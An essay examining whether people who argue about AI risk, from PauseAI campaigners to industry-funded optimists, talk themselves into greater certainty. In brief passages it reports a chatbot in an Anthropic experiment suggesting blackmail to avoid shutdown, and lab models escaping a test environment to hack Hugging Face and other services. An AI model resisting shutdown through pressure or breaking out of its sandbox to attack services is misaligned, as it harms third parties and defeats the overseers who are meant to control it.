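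The balance of incentives differs between the camps. Fear may attract more attention. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. This is only one video, and changing a title doesn't mean he changed his beliefs, but such a jump gives a creator a strong reason to choose the more alarming title next time.

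Business interests affect the optimists more. Ng's company sells AI courses, he runs a venture firm called AI Fund, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. His letter mentions none of this. Andreessen and LeCun also have business interests in AI. A financial stake can make people more careful as well as more biased, since investors who overrate a technology lose money. But this incentive to be careful applies mainly to beliefs about what AI can do. An investor probably could not profit from a correct forecast of extinction, so markets do little to correct anyone's P(doom).

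Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, has made a similar charge against the labs. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports his view that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition then pushes them towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial. Bengio called this "motivated cognition" and said that people shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image. Protecting a self-image requires no audience, unlike the applause that influences the alarmist Ng describes.

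Bengio included himself in the charge, saying it had applied to his own AI research until he thought about his children's future. This gives him some first-hand knowledge of what he describes, which Ng lacks about alarmists, although people's memories of their past thinking are unreliable.

Bengio's argument also applies to his present work. He leads LawZero, a nonprofit that receives money from the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. He told Goldman that LawZero's work had made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk share his optimism, so a wish to fit in with them would not explain it. It might come from attachment to his own research programme or from the programme's good results.

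Neither Ng nor Bengio gives evidence that the other side is more prone to self-deception. If everyone who argues for a living is prone to it, pointing it out in an opponent does nothing to show that the opponent is wrong about AI.

### Who pays for outside advocacy?

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade elite institutions to treat extinction as a serious risk. Some of the groups now want to reach the general public and pay video creators to help.

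ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its account of December 2024 to January 2026 (ControlAI, 2026) lists 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. The group had fewer than 15 staff. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel received in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 content projects, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. It also spent $8 million on advertisements for AI regulation in key American states, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

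Opponents of regulation buy support in the same way. 虎嗅网 reports that the group Build American AI offers creators $5,000 per post and has more than $140 million in political money behind it. WIRED (2026) obtained sample messages in which the creator has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. The magazine found out about the campaign when an agency invited a WIRED reporter to take part.

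Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connects Build American AI to Andreessen and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It also identifies more than 80 influencers who have "likely" accepted money to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry, including some that attack "AI doomers". Model Republic isn't neutral either, since it has ties to The Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies.

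The $140 million is a political fund and the $8 million is for an advertising campaign, so the sums can't be compared as measures of persuasion, but they show that money is available for both messages. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. According to 虎嗅网, the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused, and the firm would not tell her who was paying, so her account is the only evidence of the offer.

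Companies also pay for product promotion, sometimes far more than these fees. Google and Microsoft pay some creators $400,000 to $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months, according to Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*. These creators demonstrate AI tools and don't have to take a position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have a good reason not to annoy the sponsor.

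A large one-off fee may barely change the speaker's own beliefs because, as with the students who received $20, the money is enough to explain why the speaker made the statement. Hank Green's science channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, and he said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

The Frame Fellowship, which held the Berkeley event, looks more likely to change its participants' views. For eight weeks, experienced creators had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, so their opinions were probably vague enough for self-perception to shift them. The fellows presumably also learned a lot about AI, so even a large change in their views would not prove self-persuasion.

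Permanent staff at a donor-funded group have a financial stake that is more like equity than a fee, because the group can expect grants only as long as donors think the danger is serious. An employee who concludes that it isn't threatens everyone's salary. Staff at an industry-funded group face the same pressure in the opposite direction. Donors to both kinds of group tend to pick people who already agree with them, so the staff's confidence is not evidence that the money changed anyone's mind.

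Commentators on both sides, including Yudkowsky and Soares, Bender, and Marcus, earn money from books, newsletters and talks. Their earnings are mostly private, so nobody can say how strongly this income discourages them from changing their views. Changing position publicly is also awkward because a book stays in print with its thesis on the cover, and newsletter subscribers have often paid for a particular point of view.

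### What audiences reward

Audience capture is a commentator's drift toward whatever followers reward, and followers seem to reward agreement more than knowledge. In one experiment in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, 1,776 Americans who were either for or against abortion rights read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher either had a medical degree and long experience, or had a mechanical engineering degree and had done less research. Participants trusted the better-qualified researcher more, but whether the researcher shared their views affected their trust more than twice as much as qualifications did.

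AI risk does not yet divide the public as abortion does, so the effect may be smaller among general audiences. It may be stronger among a commentator's regular followers, since many of them came for the commentator's opinion. Such a commentator may lose more trust by changing sides than they could gain by learning the subject better.

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt (2017) tested how people judge leaders who change sides. They ran 15 studies with 5,552 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*. In one, described in Fradera's (2018) *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, either for a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") or for a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. Participants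 rated the politician, learned that he or she had since switched sides, and rated the politician again.

Participants found politicians who changed position more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if their original stance was moral rather than practical. Even people who agreed with the new position thought those who had first taken a moral stance were hypocritical, though slightly less so. The effect was modest and not significant in some of the 15 studies, but the results held when the researchers combined them all.

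When the politician attributed the change to a transformative event, such as time spent with a prisoner on death row, participants still saw hypocrisy but also gave credit for courage. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, adds that circumstances beyond the leader's control also helped, though less. An advocate who can point to a particular AI incident or test result might therefore be judged less harshly for a reversal than one whose views changed gradually.

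Morality may only partly explain the harsh reaction to hypocrisy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy*, Jacob Teeny argues that people judge hypocrites more harshly when the inconsistency surprises them. If so, the more certain someone sounded before, the more harshly people should judge their inconsistency, whatever the subject.

People also reward persistence in a failing plan. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told participants about a chief executive who had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated the executive's integrity higher when they read that the executive carried on (4.10) than when they read that the executive stopped the project (3.77). Ratings of ability did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, participants could entrust money to someone who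 had supposedly faced this choice. They handed over 60% of it to people who had carried on and 47% to people who had stopped.

### Is it safer to change a factual claim?

Scientists' reputations, however, can improve when they admit a mistake about a finding. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a researcher who had published an interesting result, then to rate the same researcher after various later events. If the researcher failed to reproduce the result and published the failure, ratings of their ethics rose by 0.44 standard deviations and of their ability by 0.26. If the researcher dismissed the failure, both fell by about 0.3. Admitting the failure raised ethics ratings more than a successful replication by someone else did.

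*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) used an invented interview in which a psychologist said either that he now doubted one of his old studies or that he had no doubts about it. Readers rated the self-critical psychologist higher on integrity and benevolence and about the same on expertise. A second study suggested that the difference came mostly from distrust of the psychologist who refused to criticise himself. *Changing Minds, Gaining Trust* (Lande-Brenner and Mayo, 2025) likewise reports that people have more trust in those who adjust their views, particularly in response to objective information.

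Reversing a moral position therefore seems to hurt a person's reputation more than reversing a factual one, but none of these experiments compares the two directly. Kreps and her colleagues compared moral stances with practical ones, and they studied politicians and managers, whom people may expect to keep their word, whereas people expect scientists to follow the evidence. Part of the apparent difference could therefore be due to profession.

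Positions on AI often mix factual and moral claims. A P(doom) estimate and the claim that language models cannot reason are both factual. A campaigner who says that no company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives is making a moral claim, as was Andreessen when he wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and that such deaths were a form of murder. Judging by the experimental evidence, a neutral public would probably think better of a forecaster who lowers a number, or a capability skeptic who admits that a prediction failed, than of someone on either side who abandons a moral position.

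However, the people who judge a well-known advocate are seldom neutral. Ebersole and colleagues say it is an open question how a scientist's reputation changes when rival camps have formed around a finding, and such camps formed around AI risk long ago. An advocate's followers may see even a revised estimate as disloyalty.

Advocates may also expect a worse penalty than they would get. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, had 281 scientists imagine that a replication had failed, either of their own work or of someone else's. The scientists rated the damage to reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 2.87 for themselves and 2.24 for another person. They also judged a colleague who admitted being wrong less harshly than one who did not (2.09 against 2.38).

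An audience may not need to be present. In a third experiment, Dorison and colleagues told some of the 1,589 participants that another person would see whether they stuck with the failing product, and others that nobody would. The two groups were about equally likely to stick with it. The researchers suggest that people may have already absorbed how others would judge them. If so, an advocate could find it hard to give up a failing position even in private.

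## Does campaigning for a pause make campaigners surer of it?

In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, written before she campaigned on AI, Elmore (2022) treated biased thinking as a real danger of politics. She was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them feared that political success requires motivated reasoning. Elmore suggested keeping discussion separate from interventions such as running for office, and said that people in political campaigns should perhaps stay out of debates about the movement's direction.

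After founding PauseAI US, she came to think this fear was greatly exaggerated. She has described people who believed the AI industry could destroy the world but were afraid to protest against it in case someone photographed them beside an oversimplified sign.

Her critics often express their worry in terms from Julia Galef's 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. A scout tries to see accurately and is glad to find their own mistakes, while a soldier defends a position and treats evidence as something to use or fend off. Galef calls motivated reasoning "soldier mindset" and recommends being a scout.

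### Elmore's defence of soldiers

Elmore answered in an essay that scouts need soldiers, because a map is worthless if nobody acts on it, and that even a scout has to fight to be heard when an officer ignores the report. She thinks campaigners should treat a protest the way a charity should treat handing out bed nets against malaria, settling their doubts beforehand and then doing it wholeheartedly. She says she was a scout when she designed PauseAI US's activities, and is an officer when she plans a protest and a soldier when she attends it. She says taking on these roles has not damaged her judgment and has probably improved it.

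She also thinks that even if campaigning did make her beliefs less accurate, the case for gaining time for safety research and regulation is simple enough not to need very accurate ones. This is reasonable for a volunteer who spends an afternoon at a march, but less so for the head of an organisation, who has to choose what to ask for and notice if the campaign is backfiring. It also doesn't help a listener who wants to treat a campaigner's confidence as evidence about AI.

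The bed net comparison leaves out the psychological problem. Protesting may change what protesters believe, and they may then help plan the next protest. Bed nets don't raise this problem, and researchers can test whether they prevent malaria.

One reader replied that Elmore was arguing from the meaning of words in a metaphor. Armies need soldiers, but that isn't evidence about whether arguing to win affects a person's thinking. Elmore also uses "soldier" to mean someone who carries out a plan, while Galef uses it to mean someone who reasons defensively. Whether someone is a scout or a soldier in Galef's sense doesn't depend on whether they go on marches. The reader added that people can act on what they know without choosing their words to persuade, so someone wary of advocacy need not oppose action.

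Another reader, who had worked in animal protection, supported Elmore. The reader said that some of the most resolute campaigners they knew were also the scouts they most admired, and that campaigning had required these people to keep switching between the two roles. Such people may exist in any movement, and an admirer's impression isn't enough to establish how common they are or whether campaigning changed them.

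### Other scouts, other maps

A third reader objected that other people had studied the question just as carefully and reached a different conclusion. A pause might let China get ahead, or drive companies to countries with weaker safeguards. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Campaigning too early might also make AI a partisan issue before the risks were clear. People who worry about these outcomes may oppose Elmore's campaign because they think it would do harm, rather than because they look down on protests.

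Participants in the debate have disagreed, for example, about the researcher Carl Shulman's position. In June 2025, Elmore wrote that Shulman had told her privately he objected only to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. A reader then quoted an interview in which Shulman had said a pause would do more good later, and that demanding one early could use up the chance to have one when it mattered most. But he had also said that a binding agreement among the great powers would be much more suitable, which partly supports Elmore's reading.

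Elmore answered the argument for waiting in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024. She said that nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. Governments also act slowly, so campaigners have to start asking long before they need the result. These are good reasons not to rely on perfect timing, but careful people can still disagree about how much support an early campaign might use up.

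This disagreement matters for Elmore's system of separate roles. The scouting produced several answers, so someone who has chosen one needs to keep listening to people who chose another. If it had produced a clear answer, little would be lost by moving on to the soldier's work.

### How sure does a protester have to be?

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, shares many of Elmore's fears about AI but finds protest harder. The forum user jacobjacob brought the two together to discuss this in autumn 2023, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Both had attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, where Miles's sign said only "Careful Now" because he wasn't sure what else would fit that he fully endorsed. He wondered how anyone becomes confident enough in a cause to give it the energy activism seems to demand. Shouting for a policy felt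 almost dishonest to him when he thought there was at least a 20% chance it would make things worse.

Elmore replied that a slogan can be less specific than a policy paper without being less true. People who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option, and they can accept both without knowing how a pause would work. A campaigner can therefore be confident that AI should be paused while still being unsure how to do it.

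This deals with uncertainty about details, but Miles was also unsure about the direction. A different answer is that people don't need to be certain in order to act. Suppose a campaign has an 80% chance of doing an amount of good *B* and a 20% chance of doing an amount of harm *H*. It is worth running, on average, if

0.8 × *B* > 0.2 × *H*

so the harm would have to be more than four times as large as the good to make it a bad bet. Someone who accepts those numbers can march while still believing that there is a one in five chance of being wrong. Galef makes a related point in her book, where she separates being certain of a claim from being self-assured in presenting it, and argues that people can persuade others with self-assurance alone.

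Miles thought it would be hard to stay so detached. A person might choose a phrase because it is persuasive, then forget why they chose it and come to believe it. They might sound more confident than they are, and then have a reason to become as confident as they sounded. They might tie their identity to a claim, so that noticing a mistake in it becomes painful. Miles said he sometimes caught himself doing these things and probably missed more cases than he caught, even though his videos are meant to explain rather than to win arguments.

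He concluded that people have to choose between honesty and effectiveness, because switching between them requires walling off part of their thinking, which is itself a departure from honesty. Elmore thought that people could switch, and that rationalists (a community devoted to reasoning well, which overlaps with effective altruism) treated a single lapse as if it ruined a person's thinking forever. She also denied that she was drifting towards whatever was easiest, since protesting had been hard, largely because her own community disliked it.

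That hostility counts against one kind of audience capture, since she was not saying what her old friends wanted to hear. But campaigners also find new supporters, and dissonance theory suggests that people who have given up a lot for a cause will find it harder to doubt. Miles's account is also an informed guess, and neither of them had measurements.

### Can one person keep the roles apart?

Elmore's report that her judgment is undamaged is weak evidence, because a campaigner who had been persuaded without noticing would say the same. The debaters showed that knowing one is playing a role does not fully protect against self-persuasion. Kokotajlo, replying to Elmore in 2025, said that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. He was writing about his struggles at OpenAI, but the point applies equally to campaigners.

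A campaigner's own words can affect her beliefs, as happened to Elmore when she led a protest at OpenAI in February 2024. One of the protest's demands was that OpenAI reverse a change to its usage policy, the rules for using its products. A Pentagon contract had followed the change. In the press release and in conversation, Elmore mistakenly called the policy OpenAI's "charter", which is the statement of its guiding principles. She later wrote that hearing her own mistaken language had "kind of convinced" her that OpenAI had broken a much more serious commitment than it had.

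When Elmore discovered the mistake, she spent hours tracking down copies, marked her corrections and told the protesters' group chat. One participant, Mikhail Samin, argued that even the corrected message misled people about the kind of work OpenAI was doing with the Pentagon, but Elmore disagreed.

The episode supports both sides. Repeating a claim did change what she believed, as Miles had feared, but she found the error and corrected it publicly, even though doing so did her some harm. The mistake was also unusually easy to correct, because anyone could compare the press release with OpenAI's documents. No document can settle whether a pause would make the world safer, so if repetition made a campaigner overconfident about that, the mistake could last for years.

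Separating planning from advocacy could still help if planners are free to change the plan. A campaign might set a date for reviewing its main demand, write down beforehand what would count against it, and give someone who doubts it a real say. Planning sessions that only decide where to hold the next protest serve the advocacy without testing the demand behind it.

Elmore told The Inside View that she would stop advocating a pause if safety were solved. But that condition would not lead her to stop if AI remained dangerous and a pause made things worse, which is what her more thoughtful critics fear. Her 2022 proposal to keep campaigners out of some discussions would have been a stronger safeguard than her later system, because it gave the roles to different people. She may have dropped it because she learned from experience that it was unnecessary, or because campaigners naturally prefer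 to think so.

Nobody has shown that Elmore, or PauseAI's members in general, became more certain through campaigning. The available accounts are anecdotes. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is by someone who made signs, trained in lobbying and joined a protest at a PauseAI gathering, and came away more supportive of PauseAI's approach. But this person had also found the group's strategy more reasonable than expected, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Elmore told Miles about another organiser, who was more confident that campaigning for a pause was good than that a pause itself was good. None of these accounts includes dated estimates of confidence from before and after campaigning, which are the minimum needed to detect a change.

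### Have the demands become more extreme?

Campaigners' demands are easier to track than their beliefs, though a demand can stay the same while campaigners grow more certain. The movement's demands seem at first sight to have hardened. According to the list in EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, the open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training models beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

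These statements have different scopes and came from different coalitions, so they can't show that anyone changed position. The demands of particular campaigners have changed much less. Elmore was already calling for an indefinite pause in the 2023 dialogue, and a few months later she described it as global and ideally based on a treaty. In 2025, she said she partly disagreed with people who think unilateral pauses are bad, but made clear that PauseAI does not advocate them, so at least in that case she kept her own opinion separate from the campaign's demand.

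In its September 2025 newsletter, PauseAI said its goal was still the one it had when Meindertsma founded it in May 2023, a global pause on the development of frontier models. It also removed the word "temporary" from its public statement. The new version asks for a treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general systems "until we know how to build them safely" and until they can be kept under democratic control. PauseAI explained that "temporary" had made some people think the pause would be short, and it offered to remove the names of signatories who disliked the change.

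PauseAI can fairly call this a clarification, because the condition for ending the pause did not change. The new wording is a better fit for people who expect the problem to take decades than for people who hoped for a short delay. It may reflect growing pessimism among members, but one deleted word is not enough to establish that, and something other than campaigning could have made them more pessimistic.

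Some newer demands are milder. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (July 2026), the writer Robin Sloan described joining protesters who walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. They wanted the head of every major lab to promise to pause if all the other major labs credibly did the same. No company would have to stop alone, and the promise would not require a treaty. Sloan found the demand elegant and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

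Campaigners have disagreed more about how to treat people who work at the labs. In 2026, PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. It said, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore's defenders answered that helping to build something that could kill everyone is wrong, and that campaigners should be free to say so. Several commenters who disliked her tone also thought PauseAI's rule was too broad. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe the two organisations as distinct, with different leaders and approaches.

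According to one commenter, Elmore has argued that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. If so, her supporters reward harsh criticism, which is the condition for audience capture. Moral condemnation may also make it harder to back down later, since audiences judge people harshly for reversing a moral stance. But PauseAI needs donors and volunteers too, and it chose a more conciliatory approach, so the rewards of campaigning evidently do not push everyone in the same direction.

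### How did campaigners respond when the labs slowed down?

In 2026 the labs began to do a little of what campaigners had asked for. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training after its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train models by trial and error, were still on hold. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The four biggest labs endorsed slower development on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

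*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people want), and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

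Web searches in early December found no statement from PauseAI or PauseAI US on this delay. Search engines can take months to list new pages, so the groups may well have responded.

Campaigners reacted differently to earlier concessions. In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. PauseAI's newsletter, listed in Reletter's *PauseAI*, ran a headline that Anthropic had called for a mechanism to pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* stressed what the company had left out and accused the labs of switching positions to suit their audience. Its examples included OpenAI, whose chief executive told Congress in 2023 that regulation was important, but which warned in 2025 that regulation would weaken America's lead over China.

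Both descriptions were accurate, because wanting the option to pause is different from asking for a pause. ControlAI's suspicion could come from years of campaigning against the labs, but it could also be a reasonable response to their record. A month later, more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort that would make a pause possible. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* replied with a larger demand.

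The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, responded more fully to the November delay. It favours a pause but is not a campaign group. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland's group wanted to pause research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would support resuming development, as slowly as possible without losing. It has therefore said in advance that it would give up the pause under conditions other than AI becoming safe.

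It is hard to detect self-persuasion from reactions like these. PauseAI wants a treaty that lasts until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely, and a delay of a few weeks at one company falls far short of that. A campaigner weighing the evidence impartially could call the delay inadequate, as could one defending a fixed position, so an unchanged demand is not a sign of bias.

The events of 2026 do bear on a more specific belief, that campaigners shouldn't wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident frightening enough to rouse the public but small enough to survive. In early 2024, Elmore told The Inside View that people often advised her to wait for one. She agreed that campaigning would be easier afterwards, but said that movements seldom arise without organisers already in place, and that the first such accident might be the fatal one. The Hugging Face hack was arguably a warning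 shot, and OpenAI paused some of its training because of it. This doesn't refute Elmore, since she had said only that a survivable warning might never come. But a campaigner willing to reconsider the plan would want to know whether the labs would have slowed down without protests. If their own accidents were enough to slow them down, there is a stronger case for a pause than in 2024 but less reason to think that getting one requires protests.

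## Do people who warn of AI catastrophe revise their views?

Critics often compare people who expect an AI catastrophe to preachers announcing the end of the world. The New York Times (2025) called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. Wennerberg (2026) applies a similar label to the AI Futures Project in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, although he presumes that safety researchers believe what they say.

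Many people have learned from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, that believers become more fervent and try harder to recruit others when their prophecy fails. If people who warn about AI behave this way, no event could change their minds, and a listener could learn very little about AI from their confidence.

### What happened to Dorothy Martin's group?

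The book describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shunned publicity then sought it.

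Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this account with UFO magazines of the time and with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine, although *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it. Festinger and Schachter's notes describe Laughead pressing visiting teenagers to rejoice that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved. Kelly thinks members called the newspapers after the prophecy failed because the newspapers were mocking them and they wanted to give their side.

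The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken, pretending to struggle with his faith, asked for help. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and "can't afford to doubt", which sounds like a clear example of dissonance. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened, and only then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

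The belief did not last. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and within two years she was saying that nobody could know the date of a cataclysm. The group dissolved, and Martin did not defend the prophecy or the message that explained its failure in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted, but he also found no sign that they promoted the prophecy again, though they went on writing and speaking about UFOs.

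The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the historian Aaron Gulyas finds Kelly's focus on recruiting too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly anticipates this objection in his paper. The psychologists had defined persistence as belief in the particular prophecy, and they did not expect the Millerites, who had predicted Christ's return in 1844, to give up Christianity. That is a fair answer, but Gulyas's point matters for AI because a person can give up a failed date and keep, or even strengthen, the belief that produced it.

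"Recanted" may also be too strong. Someone who says she never really expected a saucer has dropped a belief without admitting that she held it, much as Tetlock's experts misremembered their forecasts. Kelly also says that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. This is harder to establish than their interference, which he supports with their own notes. Gulyas doubts that any of this undermines cognitive dissonance, and the laboratory experiments on dissonance do not depend on Martin's group.

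In the same article, Kelly summarises his wider paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), which argues that failed predictions often destroy religious movements. Scholars thought otherwise partly because groups that survive are easier to find and study. An influential 1985 review cited five groups as survivors, but two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several failed predictions, though they recruited less afterwards. A similar bias could affect opinions about AI pessimists, since critics notice the ones who keep warning and not those who lose interest.

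### Why a quiet year tests so little

Even a sound theory of failed prophecy would apply poorly to AI, because most warnings about AI set no date. Martin's prophecy could not survive an ordinary 22 December. Suppose instead that someone is 90% sure AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and thinks that if this is right, there is a 3% chance of it happening in any given year. After a year without a catastrophe, their confidence should be

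(0.9 × 0.97) / (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.873 / 0.973 ≈ 89.7%

An honest forecaster would therefore lower the estimate by less than a third of a percentage point after one quiet year, and only to about 87% after ten. Quiet years do even less to test the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares. They predict what will happen *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so a year in which nobody builds it is no evidence for or against their thesis.

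In late November, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that the median forecasts were later. The forecast for 2027 was for the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills people in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 won't settle whether the warning of catastrophe was right.

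Some recent warnings do have deadlines. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally. If that doesn't happen, it will count only slightly against his forecast, because he put the chance of it not happening at about 80%.

A warning with vague timing is hard to disprove, so going another year without being disproved adds almost nothing to its credibility. People who warn about AI have views on when powerful AI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and what people should do about it. They can change any of these views without changing the others, so it helps to consider each one separately when judging whether they respond to evidence.

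### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates AI research during 2027, and in one of two endings it exterminates humanity. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the large questions, then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. They thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the specific goals it has in the scenario.

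The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of its forecast dates. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists median dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving. The table also includes the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

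| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's biggest change came earlier, between 2018 and November 2020, when the median implied by his forecasts moved from roughly 2070 to about 2030. Lifland inferred the 2070 figure from a single probability.

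When the forecasts moved to later dates in 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had retreated from a confident prediction of 2027. Lifland replied that they had never been confident of it. Both medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared, which supports his account. The year in the title was the mode, the single most likely year, which comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. But the authors chose the title, and a reader who saw nothing else would naturally have taken it for a prediction.

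The move to longer timelines in 2025 is hard to explain as self-persuasion, because it made the title of AI 2027 look worse. Lifland gives reasons for most of his changes, including corrections to the group's own model, and some of the reasons are unflattering. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them or had entered the field because they already believed them. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast to 2035, partly, he thinks, from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He may have learned from their arguments or drifted towards his colleagues' opinions, and he doesn't claim to know which.

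In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The April update relied mainly on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of how quickly this length doubles from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length at which he expected AI to replace human programmers from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change left more room for bias because it was a judgment, while the doubling time comes largely from measurements.

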